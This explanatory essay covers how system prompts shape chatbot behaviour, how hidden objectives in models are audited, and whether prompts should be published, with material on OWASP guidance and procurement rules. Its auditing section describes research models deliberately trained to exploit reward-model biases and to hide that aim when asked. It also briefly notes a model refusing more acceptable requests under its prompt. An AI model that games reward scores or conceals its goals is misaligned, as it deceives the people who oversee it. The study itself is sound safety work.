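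Suppose the kitchen shop wants to know what its rule about store credit does. It writes 100 messages from customers with faulty goods and sends each one to both versions of its assistant.

| First offer | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit | 92 | 61 |
| Refund | 5 | 30 |
| Neither | 3 | 9 |

The model offers credit first 61 times out of 100 without the rule and 92 times with it, so the rule adds only 31 percentage points. A newspaper that tested only the live assistant would see the 92 offers and might attribute them all to the rule.

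Chance could account for some of that difference. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary between repeated tests, is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 31 gives a range of about 20 to 42 points, so the rule almost certainly has an effect. If the shop had sent only ten messages to each version and got nine and six offers of credit, the difference would have been 30 points, almost the same. But the range would have run from about −6 to 66, and the rule might have done nothing.

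Duplicated instructions can mislead a tester. If the store credit rule were in both the core prompt and the tool definition, deleting either copy might change nothing, and the shop could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It would have to delete both to see the rule's effect. The result also holds only for this model with the rest of the prompt unchanged. An outsider can't run the test on a product whose text they can't edit, such as WhatsApp's support bot.

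Anthropic's Fable 5 system card includes a large comparison of this kind. Anthropic tested several models through the API without a system prompt, and on claude.ai with one. In one set of tests, another Claude model played a user over several turns, and Anthropic counted the conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The ranges are Anthropic's margins of error.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm: API, no prompt | Suicide and self-harm: claude.ai | Child safety: API, no prompt | Child safety: claude.ai |
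|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) | 89% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) | 92% (±3) | 85% (±4) |

Without a prompt, Fable 5 did worse on self-harm than the older Sonnet 4.6, though the margins of error overlap. On claude.ai it did best. Anthropic credits the system prompt, and the 38-point improvement is far too large to be chance. But this test didn't isolate the prompt's effect as well as the kitchen shop test did. Anthropic says Fable 5's results include the effects of its classifiers and model switching, and if these ran only on claude.ai, they could explain part of the difference. They probably didn't contribute much, because the new classifiers look for subjects such as hacking and biology, not distress.

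Sonnet 4.6 instead fell from 92% to 85% on child safety. The margins of error just touch, so the drop could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a longer prompt makes every model safer. Fable 5 also refused more of a broad set of sensitive but acceptable requests, 0.49% on claude.ai compared with 0.01% without a prompt.

The comparison tests the whole prompt, so it can't show which sentence had an effect. But Anthropic's staff also read the conversations for particular faults and found that the prompt corrected some better than others. It made the model less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, or to give users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned. The model's tendency to agree that self-harm works as a way of coping was "less responsive to system prompt steering", and Anthropic said it might address this in training. The recovered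 Fable 5.1 prompt contains a new sentence against this tendency, so by September Anthropic apparently still thought the instruction was necessary.

### Looking for a planted objective

Nobody can delete one lesson from a trained model to see what it contributed, as they could with a sentence in a prompt. Researchers have studied the problem by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

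They first trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began exploiting others that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit this when asked.

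Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three of them could inspect its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, much like an ordinary customer, and failed. Four teams are too few to tell whether access, skill or luck made the difference, but searching the training data can turn up documents that the model has been trained not to talk about.

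Human audits of this kind are slow, so later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent found the objective in 13% of individual investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

A successor from 2026, *AuditBench* by Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, replaced the single model with 56. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. The researchers gave an investigating agent different sets of tools and compared its success with each. Unlike the human teams in 2025, the agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals. The most effective tools used a second model to write many varied questions for the model under investigation. Some tools for examining internals worked well when the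 researchers tested them alone but helped the agent less, because it often failed to use their output well.

That is encouraging for outsiders, who usually have access only to the chat window. But the researchers had planted a behaviour in every model, while someone investigating a commercial assistant doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The training method also made a large difference in *AuditBench*. Models that learned their behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those that learned it from documents, and training models more strongly not to confess made them harder still to audit.

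## Arguments and rules about publishing prompts

Most companies don't publish their system prompts, and people disagree about whether they should. Publishing a prompt is quick because the company already has the text. It is far harder to uncover a hidden objective in a model, and Anthropic gave its auditors three days to find one that had been planted.

### The case for publication

Publishing prompts would help users tell a rule from a fault. Jonathon Ready complained that users couldn't do this with Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research, and the same complaint applies to any unpublished instruction. If the kitchen shop's assistant keeps offering store credit, the customer with the leaking kettle may think it has misunderstood the request. A customer who had read the rule would know that they only have to decline the credit. But publication helps only with behaviour that comes from a prompt.

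xAI appealed to a different benefit, public scrutiny of every change, when it promised to post Grok's prompts. Its cofounder Igor Babuschkin had already credited open prompts with exposing the line that protected Musk and Trump. xAI had no public repository in February 2025, so users must have got the line from Grok itself. A dated public file would also have given them an idea of when the line first appeared.

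Willison argues mainly on behalf of developers and heavy users, and his case doesn't depend on distrust of AI companies. A developer needs to know about something like GPT-5's hidden length setting even if OpenAI had good reasons for it.

The US government has made a narrower case, about political slant. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Whatever one thinks of the order's politics, the second exception rests on the sensible idea that people can allow for a slant they know about. Users couldn't do that with xAI's line about sources critical of Musk and Trump until somebody found it.

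### Objections and replies

Companies worry that competitors will copy their prompts. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues designed their statistical test for a company that suspects this has happened. The worry is reasonable for a firm that rents its model, because a competitor could rent the same model, paste in the prompt and have much of the product. It is less convincing for Anthropic or OpenAI, since a rival that copied the entire Fable 5.2 prompt would still not have the model. Secrecy is also weak protection because outsiders can often extract at least part of a prompt, though publication would spare copiers the effort and errors of extraction.

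Some rules work only while people don't know them. The store credit rule saves the shop money because many customers accept the first offer, and fewer would if they had read the rule. That gives the shop a reason to keep the rule secret, but it also gives customers a reason to want it published. A rule for spotting fraudulent refund claims would also stop working if it were published, but most honest customers would probably want that one kept secret. OpenAI's concern about policies that contain dangerous information is similar. In both cases the company could publish the rest of the prompt and mark where it had left something out.

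A company can publish a system prompt without putting it in the chat window, which would address OpenAI's worry that seeing hidden messages would confuse users. Few people would read anything as long as the Fable 5.2 text, but the rest could rely on those who do, as most people do with laws. Willison already does this reading for Claude by checking Anthropic's pages daily.

The most serious objection to current practice is that partial disclosure can give false reassurance. Safety looks far more prominent in Claude's published prompts than in the recovered ones, and xAI's public files lacked the lines the company later blamed for the MechaHitler posts. This is a reason for companies to say plainly what is missing, as Anthropic now does when it explains that it publishes one version of the core prompt. Anthropic could also list the other versions, with their dates and lengths, without revealing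 their text.

### Do published prompts help attackers?

An attacker may well benefit from reading a prompt, though Li and colleagues' experiment didn't isolate that effect.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, tells developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to consider the system prompt a secret or use it as a security control. So the prompt shouldn't contain passwords or database keys, and ordinary software should enforce any limit that must always hold, such as a cap on the kitchen shop's refunds.

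OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt sets limits of $5,000 a day for transactions and $10,000 in total for loans. It warns that an attacker who learns these limits could get round them. That would be possible only if the bank enforced them nowhere else. If the bank's payment software rejects transfers that exceed the daily limit, the attacker has learned only a figure that the bank may well publish.

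OWASP's guidance is not entirely consistent. It also says that the internal rules in a prompt "should be kept confidential", and it describes an attacker who reads a prompt's bans on offensive content, external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to get past them. The two positions are compatible if reading the prompt helps an attacker find a weakness faster but the weakness is what needs fixing. OWASP notes that attackers can work out many of the rules anyway by using the product and watching its answers, so it recommends separate systems to detect harmful content and check the model's output. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, it advises using several agents, each with only the access its task requires.

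OWASP published a new edition of its list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the new edition kept all ten categories but renamed this one "hidden context exposure" to cover any text in the model's context that isn't meant for users. The category fell from seventh place to eighth, according to SC Media. It now covers retrieved documents and tool descriptions, among other texts, according to the security company SecureFlag. SecureFlag considers exposure a security matter when the text contains secrets or details that make an attacker materially more capable, and advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all the hidden text.

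The new name suits products like the kitchen shop's, where the sensitive rule is in a tool definition rather than the core prompt. The basic advice has stayed the same. "Excessive agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, also rose to third place on the list, which is consistent with that advice. An assistant that can issue unlimited refunds is a bigger problem for the shop than a leaked prompt.

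In a post about Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic writes that techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks" and that it does not intend to prevent them. The same post contains a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Scoring starts with how much a technique adds to the tools an attacker already has, and stops at 0 if it adds nothing. The scale doesn't include prompt disclosure, but a recovered prompt would presumably score 0 in most cases, since learning that Claude is told not to draw Sonic, for example, doesn't help anyone break into a network.

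That position is about hacking, so there could still be other reasons to leave tool definitions unpublished. Whether a business that builds on Claude can safely reveal its own prompt is a separate question that depends on what the business has put in it.

Programmes that pay for reports of security flaws also put a low value on prompts. 0DIN offers $100 for extracting a system prompt, $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails and $15,000 for recovering its learned parameters and architecture. It marks prompt extraction as not applicable for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova and Rufus. Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt extraction only if the extracted text contained sensitive information, a position close to OWASP's.

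### What government buyers can ask for

A company can disclose its prompt to the public, to a buyer or to an authority, and US purchasing rules deal with disclosure to buyers. Under the July 2025 order, a vendor may show that it is open about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, or instead by offering specifications, evaluations or other documents. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a citizen couldn't use it to force an agency to ask for a prompt. The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

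The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's office, turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) has two tiers. Every agency that wants to buy a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data
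- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

System prompts are in the optional tier, for agencies that decide they need more. These agencies can ask for the instructions themselves, particularly those on what the model should do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If the vendor has built its product on another company's model, the agency can also ask which prompts, classifiers and filters the vendor has added, since the model developer's documents won't cover them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

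Lawfare criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The first complaint is fair, especially when an agency asks vendors only for the minimum. The second is overstated, since OMB tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and to do so before extending them.

The Department of Energy wrote its own contract clause in a May 2026 letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which has the same title as OMB's memorandum. The clause requires a contractor to provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. A description might satisfy this, so the department may never see the text. It would then have only a summary, like a customer who gets one from an assistant, but unlike the customer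 it can withhold payment from a contractor that doesn't correct a breach.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, relies more on tests. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency dropped most of the "unbiased AI" language and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model's answers accurate and objective. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes answers materially more biased or weakens the safeguards. An edited system prompt could be such a change, so an agency might learn of the edit's effect without reading the prompt.

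The June draft listed system prompts among the ways a contractor might introduce barred content, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. It also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's account of the final clause mentions no duty to hand over prompts. Testing is a reasonable substitute for seeing the prompts if the agency only wants to know whether the answers are biased, but it is a poor way to find out whether the bias comes from the prompt, the training or a filter.

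### What the EU code requires

Companies that make general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, companies that sign the code commit to describing in a Model Report how they intend a model to behave. The description must include the system prompt, the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse.

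The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies that provide models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. It doesn't apply to AI systems built on those models, so the kitchen shop would have nothing to report under it. For the large companies, the phrase "the system prompt" is also unclear. Claude has several core prompts, and developers write their own, so it isn't obvious which text belongs in a report about the model.

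The Model Report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, so the commitment doesn't make the prompt available to users. Under another part of the code, providers give relevant information to businesses that want to build on their models, and to the AI Office when it asks.

The Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A request for information could presumably include a prompt, though it isn't clear whether any regulator has yet demanded one from a chatbot's maker. An authority with this power could learn much more than outsiders did about WhatsApp's hidden notes, because it could ask for the bot's actual input and for internal messages about why someone wrote the notes. The public would then depend on the authority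 to report what it found.

### The position of outside auditors

Much of what the public knows about unpublished prompts comes from people who extracted them without asking. Neither the executive order nor OMB's memorandum covers these people. Their legal position depends on the terms of service they accepted and on laws about computer misuse and trade secrets, which vary by country. It may also depend on the method, since a court might treat someone who reads the requests leaving their own computer differently from someone who gets a company's chatbot to reveal text.

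Some companies offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules of a reporting programme. HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes, lists Anthropic's former disclosure programme as protected by its "gold standard" safe harbour. The listing's separate entry for an AI safe harbour is blank, which doesn't mean that Anthropic refused to offer one. Anthropic has since moved new reports to its bug bounty programme.

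A safe harbour for security research may offer little protection to someone who extracts a prompt to look for commercial bias. Anthropic doesn't count prompt disclosure as a security problem, so this work might fall outside the programme that offers the protection. Anthropic has said it doesn't intend to prevent such extraction, but it said so in a post about classifiers that contains no promise about lawsuits or closed accounts.

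Government buyers have a stronger legal position than researchers. In *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the law firm Wiley notes that GSA's clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. The government could therefore presumably test a product even if the vendor's standard terms forbade customers to probe it. A university researcher running the same tests would still be bound by those terms.
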